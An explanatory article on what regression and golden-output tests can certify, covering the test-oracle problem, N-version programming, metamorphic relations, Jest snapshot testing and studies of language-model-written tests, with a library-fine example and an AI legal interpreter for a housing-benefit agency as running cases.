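# Regression Tests and Golden-Output Tests: What They Can Certify, in Software and for an AI Legal Interpreter

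## What a regression test is and what it might certify

Regression testing means rerunning a fixed set of checks on a computer system each time somebody changes it, to find out whether the change has broken anything that used to work. Programmers were doing this by the 1970s, and large software companies now do it automatically, many times a day. It is harder to say what a pass proves than to describe the procedure, and the question becomes more pressing if the system is an AI that decides how a statute applies to somebody's case.

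A test case is one input together with the output that the system ought to give for it. Bender's *Testing Overview*, a chapter on how Google tests its software, gives a minimal example, which checks that a calculator program returns −3 when it subtracts 5 from 2. A regression is a test case that the system handled correctly before a change but not after it. The name comes from "regress", which *Test Selection, Minimization, and Prioritization for Regression Testing*, a textbook chapter, defines as a return to a previous and usually worse state. A regression suite is a set of test cases that someone reruns after each change to detect regressions. The suite passes if every output matches the output stored for that case.

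Yoo and Harman's 2007 survey, *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation*, describes the purpose of regression testing as providing confidence that a change does not disturb the unchanged part of the software. People who rely on a pass often want more than confidence.

### Why a change in one place breaks another

Parts of a program that nobody touched need retesting because they may depend on the changed part in ways that the person making the change often cannot see. Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book drawn from his years managing the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, put the chance that fixing one defect introduces another at 20 to 50 percent. He cites no study for the figure, so it is best read as an experienced manager's estimate. If every fix has a fixed chance p of introducing one new defect, removing a defect and all those introduced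 along the way takes 1/(1 − p) fixes on average, which is 1.25 at 20 percent and 2 at 50 percent. Brooks gave two reasons why fixes introduce defects. A defect that appears as a local failure often has effects across the whole system, and the person who repairs it is usually not the person who wrote the code.

In one expensive example, the fault went unnoticed for seven years. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had order-routing code called Power Peg that sent a customer's order to the market as a series of smaller ones. A counter added up the shares traded and stopped the code once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) states that Knight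 did not retest Power Peg afterwards.

Nobody noticed the broken counter until August 1, 2012. Knight had just installed new code that reused the on-off setting that once activated Power Peg, but a technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. On that server, the setting activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter. It generated 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. An old test case, such as one checking that an order for 100 shares stops at 100, would probably have exposed the broken counter in 2005. That assumes Knight would have kept test cases for retired code, which is doubtful, and the test would not have caught the reused setting or the missed server.

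The dependency can also be an assumption. Cloudflare (2025) describes an outage on November 18 of that year at the company, which carries and protects traffic for other people's websites. Its engineers had changed the permissions on a database so that users could see more information about the tables. Elsewhere in the company's systems, a routine query requested a list of columns from that database every few minutes, on the assumption that the list would cover only one part of the database. After the change, the list contained duplicates, which doubled the size of the file that the query produced. The file exceeded a limit in the software that routes traffic, the software failed, and visitors to customers' sites got error pages for about three hours. The permissions change did what its designers intended, and the query had worked until that morning.

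Other parts of a program may even depend on a bug. Bender points out that engineers write code around known bugs, so a fix can cause a new failure. If a date function is always one day behind and a report adds a day to compensate, correcting the function makes the report wrong. Two changes that are harmless on their own can also cause a failure together. Tannenbaum's *Continuous Integration*, another chapter on Google's practice, describes pairs of changes that touch completely different files but together make a test fail. Any given change is rarely involved in such a conflict, but at Google's scale these conflicts happen most days.

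### How regression suites became routine

Programmers were slow to treat testing as a separate job. *The History of Software Testing*, a timeline by Meerts and Graham, lists a 1957 book review in which Charles Baker of the RAND Corporation distinguished program testing from debugging. It dates the first test team to 1958, when Gerald Weinberg formed one for Project Mercury, the first American human spaceflight program. In 1967 William Elmendorf of IBM called for a disciplined approach to testing. A 1972 symposium at the University of North Carolina led to a book on test methods the following year.

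By 1975 Brooks was using the phrase "regression testing" in passing. He wrote that in theory one must rerun "the entire bank of test cases previously run against the system" after each fix. Practice had to come close to that ideal, he warned, and this was very costly. He also reported Betty Campbell's observation at MIT that bugs found and solved in earlier releases tended to reappear in a new one, which fits the literal sense of "regression".

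In their survey, Yoo and Harman call Brooks's ideal "retest-all". A suite tends to grow with its software until running all of it may be impractical, so much of the later research is about removing redundant cases, selecting the cases relevant to a particular change, and running the most revealing cases first. Yoo and Harman credit Leung and White with the first systematic approach, which sorted existing test cases by what a change does to them. The tester can skip cases that run only unchanged code for now, but needs to rerun those that run changed code. Leung and White called a third group obsolete. A case can become obsolete when the specification changes and the stored answer is no longer right, and it can remain in the suite without anyone noticing.

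Automation made the practice a daily habit. Bender dates the shift to the early 2000s and gives the example of the Google Web Server, which answers search queries. The server was in trouble in 2005, and at one point the team had to withdraw more than 80 percent of its releases because of bugs that affected users. The team's technical lead then required every new code change to come with tests, which ran continuously. Within a year, emergency releases fell by half, although the team was making more changes than ever. This is a company's account of its own success with no comparison group, and a team in that much trouble may have changed other habits too. Still, the improvement was large enough to persuade other teams at Google to copy the policy.

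Google's present system finds all the tests that depend on a proposed change and runs them before the programmer can submit it, as *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) describes. But *Regression Testing in Remote and Hybrid Software Teams* (2026) still ranks regression testing among the most resource-intensive phases of software development. An earlier paper from Google, *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing*, acknowledged that even the company's "enormous resources" did not allow it to test each code change individually. *Formalizing Regression Testing for Agile and Continuous Integration Environments* (2025) includes limited testing time in its definitions, so when the whole suite does not fit, someone has to choose which tests to run. "The suite passed" can therefore mean that a chosen part of it passed, and anyone relying on the result should ask which cases ran.

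### A library fine

A program small enough to check by hand makes it easier to see what a pass is worth. A library fines its readers 20 cents for each day a book is late, up to a maximum of $10, and charges readers under 18 nothing. The program takes two inputs, the reader's age a and the number of days late d, and should compute

fine(a, d) = $0 if a < 18, and otherwise the smaller of $0.20 × d and $10.

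The maximum takes effect on day 50. If the program accepts ages from 0 to 120 and delays from 0 to 365 days, there are 121 ages and 366 delays, or 44,286 combinations.

Suppose a programmer makes a common mistake and writes "18 or under" where the rule has "under 18". The faulty version also exempts 18-year-olds, so it gives the wrong fine for an 18-year-old who is anywhere from 1 to 365 days late. That makes 365 wrong answers, fewer than one in a hundred of the possible inputs. Both versions give the same fine for every other input, including an 18-year-old who is on time and owes nothing.

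| Reader's age | Days late | Right fine | Faulty program's fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 30 | 60 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 12 | 10 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| 18 | 10 | $2.00 | $0.00 |

### What a pass might show

Someone changes the fine program, reruns the suite, and every output matches. People then say "the tests pass", and they may mean any of three things:

- **The no-change claim:** the system's outputs on the stored cases are the same as before.
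- **The tested-case claim:** the system's outputs on the stored cases are right.
- **The untested-case claim:** the system's outputs on other cases are right too.

The no-change claim can be true while the tested-case claim is false. Suppose the library had the faulty program from the start, and its programmer built the suite by running the program on the four inputs in the table and saving the outputs without checking them. (Testers call an output saved for later comparison a golden output.) The saved fine for the 18-year-old is $0. A year later the programmer tidies up the code, leaves the slip in, and reruns the suite. The new version returns $0 again, so the suite passes. The outputs for the four stored cases haven't changed, but one of them is wrong by two dollars.

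The same gap can appear even if the suite was correct when the programmer wrote it. Suppose the program follows the rule, and the stored fine for the 18-year-old is $2. The library then extends its exemption to everyone under 21, and nobody updates the program or the suite. The output still matches the stored fine, but the correct fine is now $0, so the test case is what Leung and White call obsolete.

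Barr, Harman and colleagues write in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that regression testing rests on an implicit assumption that the previous version can serve as an oracle, meaning whatever decides whether an output is right. In practice, this assumption links the claim that an output is unchanged to the claim that it is right. If the old version was right and the rules haven't changed, an output that is the same as before is also right. Comparing the outputs cannot establish either condition.

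The tested-case claim can hold while the untested-case claim fails. Suppose a more careful programmer works out the stored fines by hand from the library's rule but stores only the first three rows of the table. The choice looks sensible because those rows cover an ordinary fine, the maximum and the exemption for children. The program is correct at first, but while making another change, the programmer rewrites the age check and makes the slip. All three outputs still match and are still right, yet the change has introduced 365 regressions, all outside the suite. Edsger Dijkstra was describing this gap in 1969 when he remarked that testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence.

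Interpreting a failed suite takes the same care. If the library's programmer corrects the mistake, a suite that recorded $0 for the 18-year-old will fail because the program has improved. The no-change claim is then false, even though the tested-case claim is true.

### The same check on an AI legal interpreter

An AI legal interpreter is an AI system that decides how a legal text applies to given facts. Suppose a public agency that pays housing benefit wants to use one and expects to replace the underlying model from time to time. It could collect a fixed set of reference rulings, which are decided legal cases with their facts and outcomes, and require every new version of the interpreter to reproduce all the outcomes before it goes into use. The agency would want a pass to certify that the new version decides those cases as the old one did, so that two people with the same facts do not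 get different answers because one of them applied after an upgrade. It would also want a pass to certify that the reproduced outcomes are correct in law, including after a court or the legislature has changed the rules. Most of all, it would want to know that the system will decide correctly for the next applicant, whose facts will probably match none of the reference rulings exactly.

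## Deciding what the right output is: the test-oracle problem

The library's programmer can work out the right fine for any reader in a few seconds, but many programs are much harder to check. An engineer writes a program to predict how a bridge will sway in a storm because she does not know the answer, and she has nowhere to look it up afterwards. Testers call the difficulty of telling a program's right outputs from wrong ones the oracle problem.

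Barr and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The classic account of the problem came four years later, in Elaine Weyuker's "On Testing Non-testable Programs". Weyuker objected to the usual assumption that a tester can always tell whether an output is right. She called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if the right answer can be found in theory but is too difficult to find in practice. Some programs are non-testable because people wrote them "in order to determine the answer in the first place". Others produce too much output for anyone to check it all. Weyuker also included programs whose tester has misunderstood what they should do. A library programmer who wrongly believes that the exemption covers readers of "18 or under" will approve a $0 fine for an 18-year-old.

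An oracle can make two kinds of error. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls it a miss when the tester believes that the program passed although it did something wrong, and a false alarm when the tester believes that it failed although it behaved properly. Barr and colleagues define the same distinction formally. Let G be a perfect oracle, which accepts exactly the right outputs. A real oracle D is sound if G accepts everything that D accepts, and complete if D accepts everything that G accepts. An unsound oracle produces misses, and an incomplete one produces false alarms. Oracles in general cannot be both sound and complete, and many give no verdict on some inputs.

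### Four kinds of oracle

Barr and colleagues sort oracles by where the knowledge of the right output comes from. A specified oracle uses an explicit statement of what the program should do. The library's formula is one, because it gives the correct fine for any age and delay. Comparing the program's output with the formula exposes the mistake about 18-year-olds as soon as a test includes one who is late. Programmers can also write parts of a specification into the program as assertions, which are conditions the computer checks during a run, such as "the fine is never more than $10". That assertion would catch a missing maximum but not a wrong age limit.

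Often no specification is precise enough to use, and those that exist go out of date quickly. A specification can also be wrong, so a mismatch may be due to a fault in the specification rather than the program. Some expected outputs are too exact, which *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) illustrates with sorting. Suppose a program must list a library's readers alphabetically by surname, and two are called Smith. If nobody has specified which Smith comes first, both orders are right, but a test that stores one complete list will reject the other order. Checking that the surnames are in order and that no reader is missing would avoid this false alarm.

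Testers without a usable specification can look for evidence of the right output elsewhere, such as in an older version of the program, a different program, a manual or the records of past runs. Barr and colleagues call an oracle built from such evidence a derived oracle. A golden output is a derived oracle that takes little work to create, because snapshot tools can record thousands of outputs automatically. It catches any difference from the old version on the stored cases, but it doesn't catch faults the old version already had, as with the library's saved $0 fine.

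The kind of change determines how far old outputs can serve as an oracle. If a programmer fixes a fault without changing the requirements, the old expectations still apply, except any that recorded the fault. A new feature needs additional expectations. If the requirements change, somebody has to replace part of the old oracle. For instance, when the library extends its exemption to everyone under 21, the right fine changes for 1,095 possible inputs (three ages times 365 delays) and stays the same for all the others.

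Some tools infer likely general rules from past runs. Daikon, for example, starts with a set of possible conditions and discards any that a run violates. If every reader with a late book in the library's test runs was an adult, Daikon might produce the rule that a late book always brings a fine. Checking later runs against that rule would then raise a false alarm the first time a 12-year-old had a late book and was correctly not fined.

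An implicit oracle checks for events that are nearly always errors, such as crashes, so it requires no knowledge of the program's purpose. Testers can therefore feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and wait for it to fail. They often use this technique, called fuzzing, to find security holes. But an implicit oracle misses any wrong answer that looks like an ordinary one, such as when a program wrongly charges an 18-year-old nothing. It also occasionally raises a false alarm, because a crash can be the desired behavior in a system built to find crashes.

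If none of these is available, a person has to judge the output. A human oracle can catch faults that nobody thought to write a rule about. Reference rulings also come from human oracles, since a judge or tribunal decided each outcome. But people are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes. Barr and colleagues cite a study by Staats and colleagues in which people misclassified half of the incorrect conditions that Daikon had inferred from a set of Java programs. Afshan and colleagues found that people judged test inputs faster and more accurately when the text resembled real language than when it was random characters.

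### Comparison with a second program

When no specification is precise enough to compute the right output from, a tester can have someone else write a second version of the program, which Davis and Weyuker called a pseudo-oracle. The tester runs both programs on the same input and investigates any difference in their outputs. Engineers of critical systems use a related technique, N-version programming, in which several versions run side by side and the majority's output is treated as correct.

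Both techniques assume that programmers who work separately will rarely make mistakes that show up on the same inputs. If two programs each independently fail on one input in a thousand, they will fail together on only one input in a million. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave the same requirements to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each student wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the experiment.

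Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further random inputs. They compared the results with those of a 28th program, which earlier researchers had already run on several million test cases. Each run produced 241 results, and a discrepancy in any one of them counted as a failure. Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave fully correct results on 99% of the inputs.

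But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, whereas independence would predict about 126, given how often each program failed on its own. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed at once. The statistical test rejected independence, with a result about 100 standard deviations from what that assumption predicted.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand afterwards. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a programmer can measure the angle they form at one of the points. They lie on a line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the rounding the programs used. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people go wrong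 in the same places even if they work separately.

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. The most prominent was Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, joined by his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had followed a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the task was too small to allow much variety. They also cited their own UCLA study, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

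About five years after their first results appeared, Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. Counting identical faults could not settle the dispute, because programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. The UCLA team had not published the data needed to test for independence. A later NASA-led experiment, with 20 programs and Kelly among the researchers, did test for independence and also rejected it. Knight and Leveson conceded that their result applied only to the problem they had used, and that all the university experiments, including their own, relied on students.

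The reply is convincing on independence, and the NASA result makes it hard to blame one careless class. But a second program can still be useful. By the reply's figures, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority vote among three of the programs failed on about 40. Voting therefore helped a great deal, though far less than it would have if the programs had failed independently, in which case the vote would have failed on roughly one input in a million.

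Joseph objected that two versions which fail in different ways do not outvote a correct one, and this objection carries more weight in testing than it did in the original dispute. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that can't produce a majority has failed anyway, which is fair for a missile defense system in operation. In testing, though, disagreement between two programs is useful because it reveals the fault. The tester misses a failure only when both programs give the same wrong output, so the number of misses can't exceed the number of joint failures.

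The question has become practical again because language models have made additional versions easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes renewed experiments with generating many programs from one specification. Versions from a single model may well share more mistakes than versions written by students 3,000 miles apart.

### Relations between outputs

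A tester who does not know the right answer to any single question may still know how two answers should relate. A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a stated way. The sine function from trigonometry gives a simple example. It repeats every 2π, so sin(x) = sin(x + 2π) for every x. To test a sine program with this relation, the tester

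1. picks an input, such as x = 1, and runs the program on it;
2. adds 2π to get a second input, about 7.283, and runs the program on that;
3. compares the two outputs, allowing for a tiny rounding difference.

The tester does not need to know the sine of 1. If the outputs differ, at least one of them is wrong, although the relation does not show which.

Suppose the program treats its input as degrees instead of radians. It returns 0.017 for the first input and 0.127 for the second, and the relation exposes the fault. If the program computes the cosine by mistake, it returns 0.540 both times, because the cosine also repeats every 2π, and the relation misses the fault. A second relation, sin(−x) = −sin(x), catches the cosine but would accept a program that returns twice the sine. That program fails a third relation, sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1, because the sum comes to 4. Each extra relation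 rules out more wrong programs, but a tester can seldom be sure that the relations together leave only the right one.

For the library, one natural relation is that keeping a book one more day never lowers the fine:

fine(a, d + 1) ≥ fine(a, d).

With 121 ages and 365 pairs of consecutive days, a computer can check all 44,165 combinations in an instant, and nobody has to work out any of the fines by hand. Suppose a programmer mishandles the maximum, so that the program charges 20 cents a day while the total is below $10 and otherwise returns zero. The program then charges a 30-year-old $9.80 after 49 days and nothing after 50, which violates the relation and exposes the error.

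The program with the slip about 18-year-olds passes all 44,165 comparisons, because it charges an 18-year-old $0 every day and so the fine never falls. It also satisfies the relation that a reader who is a year older never pays less, because it just starts charging at 19 instead of 18. A tester can catch the slip by checking that all readers aged 18 or over pay the same fine for the same delay, since the program charges an 18-year-old $0 and a 30-year-old $2 for ten days. But to write that relation, the tester has to know that 18-year-olds count as adults. A tester who had misread the rule in the same way as the programmer would start the comparison at 19 and miss the slip.

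Metamorphic relations can also raise false alarms. If the library began treating a book as lost after 60 days and charging a flat $5 replacement fee instead of the fine, the amount owed would correctly fall from $10 to $5. A tester unaware of the new policy would report a fault.

The idea extends beyond arithmetic. Barr and colleagues describe how Zhou and colleagues tested search engines by checking whether related searches gave consistent results. Other researchers have used metamorphic relations to test tax software. For programs whose output varies from run to run, requiring two outputs to be equal is usually too strict, so testers compare them statistically. The main obstacle is finding good relations, which people still mostly did by hand when Barr and colleagues wrote their survey.

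### Expected outputs written by language models

Programmers now often ask language models to write their tests, including the expected outputs. A model may read the program, work out what it does, and record that as the correct output, even if the program is faulty.

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often this happens. They took 145 past changes to three large open-source projects and planted small faults in the changed code. They kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. They then gave a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the code from before the change and the faulty code from after it, and asked for tests of the changed lines. They ran every test on both the faulty and the correct code.

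Of the 16,416 tests, 2,482 (15%) passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, because they had recorded the fault as the expected behavior. Only 626 (4%) did the opposite and revealed the fault, and the rest did not distinguish the two versions. In one case, the planted fault reversed a check in SciPy, a library for scientific computing, so that an ordinary call produced an error, and the model wrote a test that required the error. A programmer who later repairs the fault will see this test fail and may think the repair has broken something. Depending on the project, 83% to 91% of the tests that had recorded a fault as expected behavior still did so at the end of the period the researchers followed.

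The set-up made copying likely because the model had no separate statement of what the code should do, and it kept revising each test until the test passed on the faulty code or the model ran out of attempts. However, existing test-writing tools work in much the same way and would have discarded the 626 useful tests because those tests failed on the code being tested.

Models write tests that find more faults when they are given a description of the task and not the code. For *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty solutions to programming exercises and asked five models to write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the task description alone detected 25%. Showing a model both the description and the code was hardly better than showing it the code alone, and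 asking it to reason step by step or check its own work did not close the gap. Both sets of tests ran nearly the same share of the code, so Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the difference lies in the expected outputs.

Ma and Eistv (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, found a similar pattern with real bugs. When models wrote expected outputs from plain-language requirements without seeing the code, those outputs agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program.

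Even so, 25% is low, partly because Konstantinou and colleagues left out the easy faults and chose the hardest one they had for each exercise. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also concentrated on difficult faults, but supplied both a written specification and inputs known to trigger the faults. The resulting tests still detected at most about 30% of them.

Models do well in some comparisons. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), tests from a model that could look up relevant context detected faults at four times the rate of general-purpose tests written by people. The benchmarks included 29 historical bugs from Python projects. That is a small number, and general-purpose human tests are a fairly weak baseline, but the result is a reminder that people's tests miss many faults too.

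The same problem arises when a model judges an expected output it did not write. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) gave models correct expected outputs together with either correct or faulty code. With the fullest information about the code, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of these outputs when the code was correct and 47% when it was faulty. The models also did worse when the researchers replaced descriptive names in the tests with meaningless ones, which suggests that the models used the names as clues to what the programmer intended.

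Some of these studies used small models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini, the last of which is also old. Stronger models will probably make fewer mistakes when they have a clear description to work from, but they cannot make up for a missing one. Given only the faulty program for calculating fines, neither a model nor a person can tell whether the library meant to exempt 18-year-olds.

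### Choosing an oracle

Most systems need more than one oracle, because the best source of right answers is usually too expensive to use for every case. A tester can choose among them as follows.

1. Before running the program, write down what would make an output right. It may be a formula, a contract, a statute or the judgment of a named expert. If it is precise enough, have someone who has not seen the program's outputs work out the expected ones from it.
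2. Store only what that authority requires. If either Smith may come first, the test should accept both orders.
3. If working out every answer costs too much, do it for a few cases, including those on either side of each limit (ages 17 and 18, days 49, 50 and 51). Use metamorphic relations for the rest, and ask of each one which faults would satisfy it. Crash detection costs almost nothing, so leave it on throughout.
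4. If a second program exists, compare the two and investigate every disagreement. Have a person check some of the cases where they agree as well, particularly in the parts of the problem that people find difficult.
5. If a language model writes the expected outputs, give it the requirements and withhold the code. Then have a person check its answers against the requirements. In 65 of the 83 studies that *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviewed, a model wrote the oracle and some other mechanism applied it. A test of this kind looks the same whether its expected output came from a requirement or from the code, so record the source with each one.
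6. If the only available answer is the program's own earlier output, store it and mark it as unchecked until somebody has compared it with the authority from step 1.

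## Recording outputs and rerunning the suite after each change

When a program's own earlier output is the only practical oracle, the tester runs the program on chosen inputs, stores the outputs, reruns the program after a change, compares the new outputs with the stored ones, and accepts or rejects each difference. A computer can do every step except the last, which requires a person to decide whether the new output is better or worse than the old one.

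### Snapshots in Jest

Jest, a popular framework for testing JavaScript programs, automates this routine. Its users call a golden output a snapshot. Jest's *Snapshot Testing*, a page of the framework's documentation, describes the procedure:

1. The programmer writes a test that runs some code and ends with the instruction `toMatchSnapshot()`. The test contains no expected output.
2. On the first run, Jest writes the output to a text file. It has nothing to compare the output with, so the test passes whatever the output is.
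3. The programmer saves the snapshot file alongside the code, where colleagues can review it.
4. On later runs, Jest compares the new output with the snapshot. If they differ, the test fails and Jest prints the differences.
5. The programmer either fixes the code or accepts the new output. The command `jest --updateSnapshot`, or `-u` for short, replaces every failing snapshot at once. An interactive mode goes through the failures one at a time instead.

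A new snapshot always passes, so by default Jest does not write any on the servers that run a team's tests automatically. If it did, a test would pass there without any comparison whenever a programmer forgot to save the snapshot file with the code. Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* that deleting a snapshot has the same effect as never having recorded it. The next run stores whatever the program produces without checking it.

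### Recording what old code does

Golden outputs are especially useful for old code that nobody fully understands. A programmer changing such code may have no specification to write tests from, but can still record what the code does now and check that it keeps doing it. Michael Feathers, in *Characterization Testing*, calls such checks characterization tests because they describe the code's actual behavior, whether or not anyone wants it. Others, including The Code Whisperer in *Surviving Legacy Code with Golden Master and Sampling*, call the technique "golden master".

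Feathers's example is a short, badly written function that seems to remove formatting tags from a web page's text. He gives it the input "plain text" and deliberately writes an expected output that is almost certainly wrong. The test fails, and the error message shows that the function returned "plain text" unchanged. He makes that the expected output, gives the test a descriptive name, and moves on to another input.

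One of Feathers's later tests records that the function turns the input "<>" into nothing. He says that asking whether this is a bug is a trick question, because the answer depends on what the users need. He recommends leaving such a test in place until somebody decides whether the behavior is a bug. He writes, "When a system goes into production, in a way, it becomes its own specification." Early in his career, he fixed what he had been told was a bug, and users complained because they had come to depend on it.

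People easily write tests that cannot fail, so the programmer starts with a wrong expected output to see the test fail once. ploeh blog's *Empirical Characterization Testing* (2025) points out that the programmer can still introduce the mistake afterwards, when editing the test to make it pass. The blog's author prefers to write the test with the output he expects, see it pass, deliberately break the program, and check that the test now fails. The library's programmer could temporarily delete the $10 maximum, confirm that the test for a book 60 days late fails, and then restore the maximum.

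In an earlier paper, Feathers (2002) called a set of such tests a "test covering" and said that it introduces an invariant, something that stays fixed while the programmer changes the rest. A characterization test supports only this no-change claim until somebody checks the recorded output.

### Telling a regression from a repair

Suppose the library's programmer takes snapshots of the program with the faulty age check. For an 18-year-old who returns a book five days late, Jest stores a fine of $0.00, although the rule gives 5 × $0.20 = $1.00. When someone corrects the age check, the program returns $1.00 and the test fails.

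Now suppose that the person who corrects the age check also deletes the $10 maximum by accident. Two of the four snapshots fail:

| Reader's age | Days late | Stored fine | New fine | Fine under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 30 | 60 | $10.00 | $12.00 | $10.00 |
| 12 | 10 | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| 18 | 5 | $0.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |

Jest reports both failures as an old value and a new one. The fine has gone up in both, and one command would accept both new values. Only the last column, which Jest does not have, distinguishes the repair from the regression.

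Before looking at the results, a reviewer can write down which stored outputs the change should alter. Correcting the age check should affect only 18-year-olds with late books, so the new fine for the 30-year-old is suspicious even before anyone checks the arithmetic. If an expected difference doesn't appear, that suggests the correction did not work. If the programmer was only tidying up the code, no output should change, and every difference needs an explanation.

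The reviewer should then work out the right output for each difference from the authority, here the library's rule, without relying on the old or new output. The change is a regression if the old output was right and the new one is wrong, and a repair if the reverse is true. Both outputs can be wrong, as when a half-finished correction raises the 18-year-old's fine from $0.00 to $0.80. Both can also be right, as when two readers called Smith swap places in an alphabetical list, which means the test was too strict. If the library has changed its rule, the reviewer should judge the new output by the new rule. The reviewer should accept the right outputs one at a time and record the reason with each.

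With old code, there may be no authority to consult. The reviewer can then tell that the behavior has changed but not whether it has improved, and has to ask the people who use the program.

### What counts as a match

The simplest comparison requires the new output to be identical to the stored one, so it fails even on differences that do not matter. Developers whom Fujita and colleagues surveyed complained that renaming a style on a web page broke every related snapshot, and that differences in spacing or order also caused failures. An exact comparison also misses any fault that was already in the stored output and any fault that does not affect the output, such as when a program prints the correct fine but fails to save it.

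Some outputs change from run to run even when the program is correct. Suppose the library prints a receipt with the fine, the date and a new receipt number each time. A snapshot of the whole receipt would fail on every run. Jest lets the programmer allow any date or any number in chosen fields while requiring an exact match everywhere else. The test will then still pass if a receipt is dated 1970 or if two receipts have the same number.

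Jest's documentation also suggests replacing the computer's clock with a fixed time during the test, so that every run should produce the same date and the comparison can detect an incorrect one. But a test that always sets the clock to March 14 cannot reveal a fault that appears only on February 29.

Numbers create a different difficulty because computers round them. Many programming languages calculate 3 × 0.2 as 0.6000000000000001, and a harmless change in the order of the arithmetic can alter the last digit. A numerical tolerance accepts any result close enough to the stored one. For the fine program, a tolerance of a tenth of a cent would ignore rounding and catch every difference that matters to a reader. A tolerance of 25 cents would let through a program that counts one day too many, which makes the fine only 20 cents too high. Small errors can also add up if the tester stores the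 new output after each accepted change. Ten changes that are each within the tolerance can then move the result by up to ten times that amount.

The tester must also decide how much of the output to store. A snapshot of the fine alone would miss a receipt with the wrong reader's name on it. A snapshot of the whole receipt would catch that, even if nobody had thought of testing names. One developer in the survey by Fujita and colleagues valued snapshots because programmers test the value they expect to change, while a snapshot may show that another value has changed too.

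A large snapshot makes it hard to see what the test is for. WordPress's *Overusing snapshots*, a guide for contributors to the publishing software, warns that this can confuse even the test's author, who may then save a wrong snapshot. It recommends stating the important facts explicitly, for instance that pressing a certain key merges a paragraph into the quotation above it. The guide says these tests check less of the output, but that separate, faster tests compare the full content.

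### Whether anyone reads the differences

A suite of snapshots protects a program only if people look at the differences before accepting them. The largest body of evidence on how programmers use snapshots comes from *Understanding Snapshot Testing in Practice* (Cruz, 2024), a master's thesis on 569 open-source projects that use Jest. The projects contained 34,866 snapshot tests, and Cruz read a random sample of 380. Of these, nearly half tested the user interface and about a quarter tested server-side code. About 89% checked normal behavior, and only 11% checked errors or other exceptional cases.

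The tests were mostly short, with a median of 14 lines. Cruz classified the 29 tests (7.6%) longer than 53 lines as oversized. These line counts exclude snapshots kept in separate files, which at least 61% of the tests used. Fujita and colleagues show an eight-line test with a snapshot of about 250 lines, so a short test may still give the reviewer a lot to read.

Cruz also analyzed 21,910 automatic test runs from 260 of the projects. Snapshot mismatches caused 1,129 of the 6,402 failures, which is about 18% of failed runs and 5% of all runs. Cruz had expected more, because practitioners often complain that snapshots break easily, and suggested two possible explanations: developers work carefully, or they deal with mismatches on their own computers before sharing their code. But a developer who accepts every new snapshot without reading it before sharing the code will also produce a passing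 run, so we can't tell careful teams from careless ones using these figures.

More direct evidence of carelessness comes only from developers' opinions. Fujita and colleagues asked developers who had worked on snapshot tests what problems they faced. Of the 60 whose answers they used, 17 (28%) said snapshots were hard to review or interpret, and 10 (17%) said it was easy to overlook a problem or update a snapshot by accident. One wrote that large snapshots end up being "ignored or updated without thought". Only about one in twenty invited developers took part, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply. Neither Cruz nor Fujita and colleagues measured how often developers accept a snapshot without reading it.

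Snapshots can expose faults. In 51 projects, Fujita and colleagues planted small faults in the code and counted how many the tests detected. The median project's tests detected 28.8% of them without snapshot tests and 36.5% with them. They counted a fault as detected if any test failed, but a developer who then ran the update command would have stored the faulty output as the expected output. The experiment therefore measures what snapshots can reveal to someone who reads them.

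Jest's documentation and the 50 articles, forum posts and other documents that Cruz reviewed propose several remedies:

- Save snapshot files with the code and review changes to them as carefully as changes to the code.
- Keep each snapshot small. Some teams use a tool that rejects large ones.
- Name each test after the output it should have. A reviewer who sees $0.00 under the name "charges an 18-year-old $1.00 for five days" will notice the mistake at once.
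- Never let the automatic test servers update snapshots. Developers should do that themselves, after looking at the differences.

There is little evidence that these practices work. Thirteen of the 50 documents recommended using snapshots in code review, and seven recommended small ones, but these counts measure only how popular the advice is. Neither study tested whether any of the practices reduces the number of wrong snapshots that developers accept.

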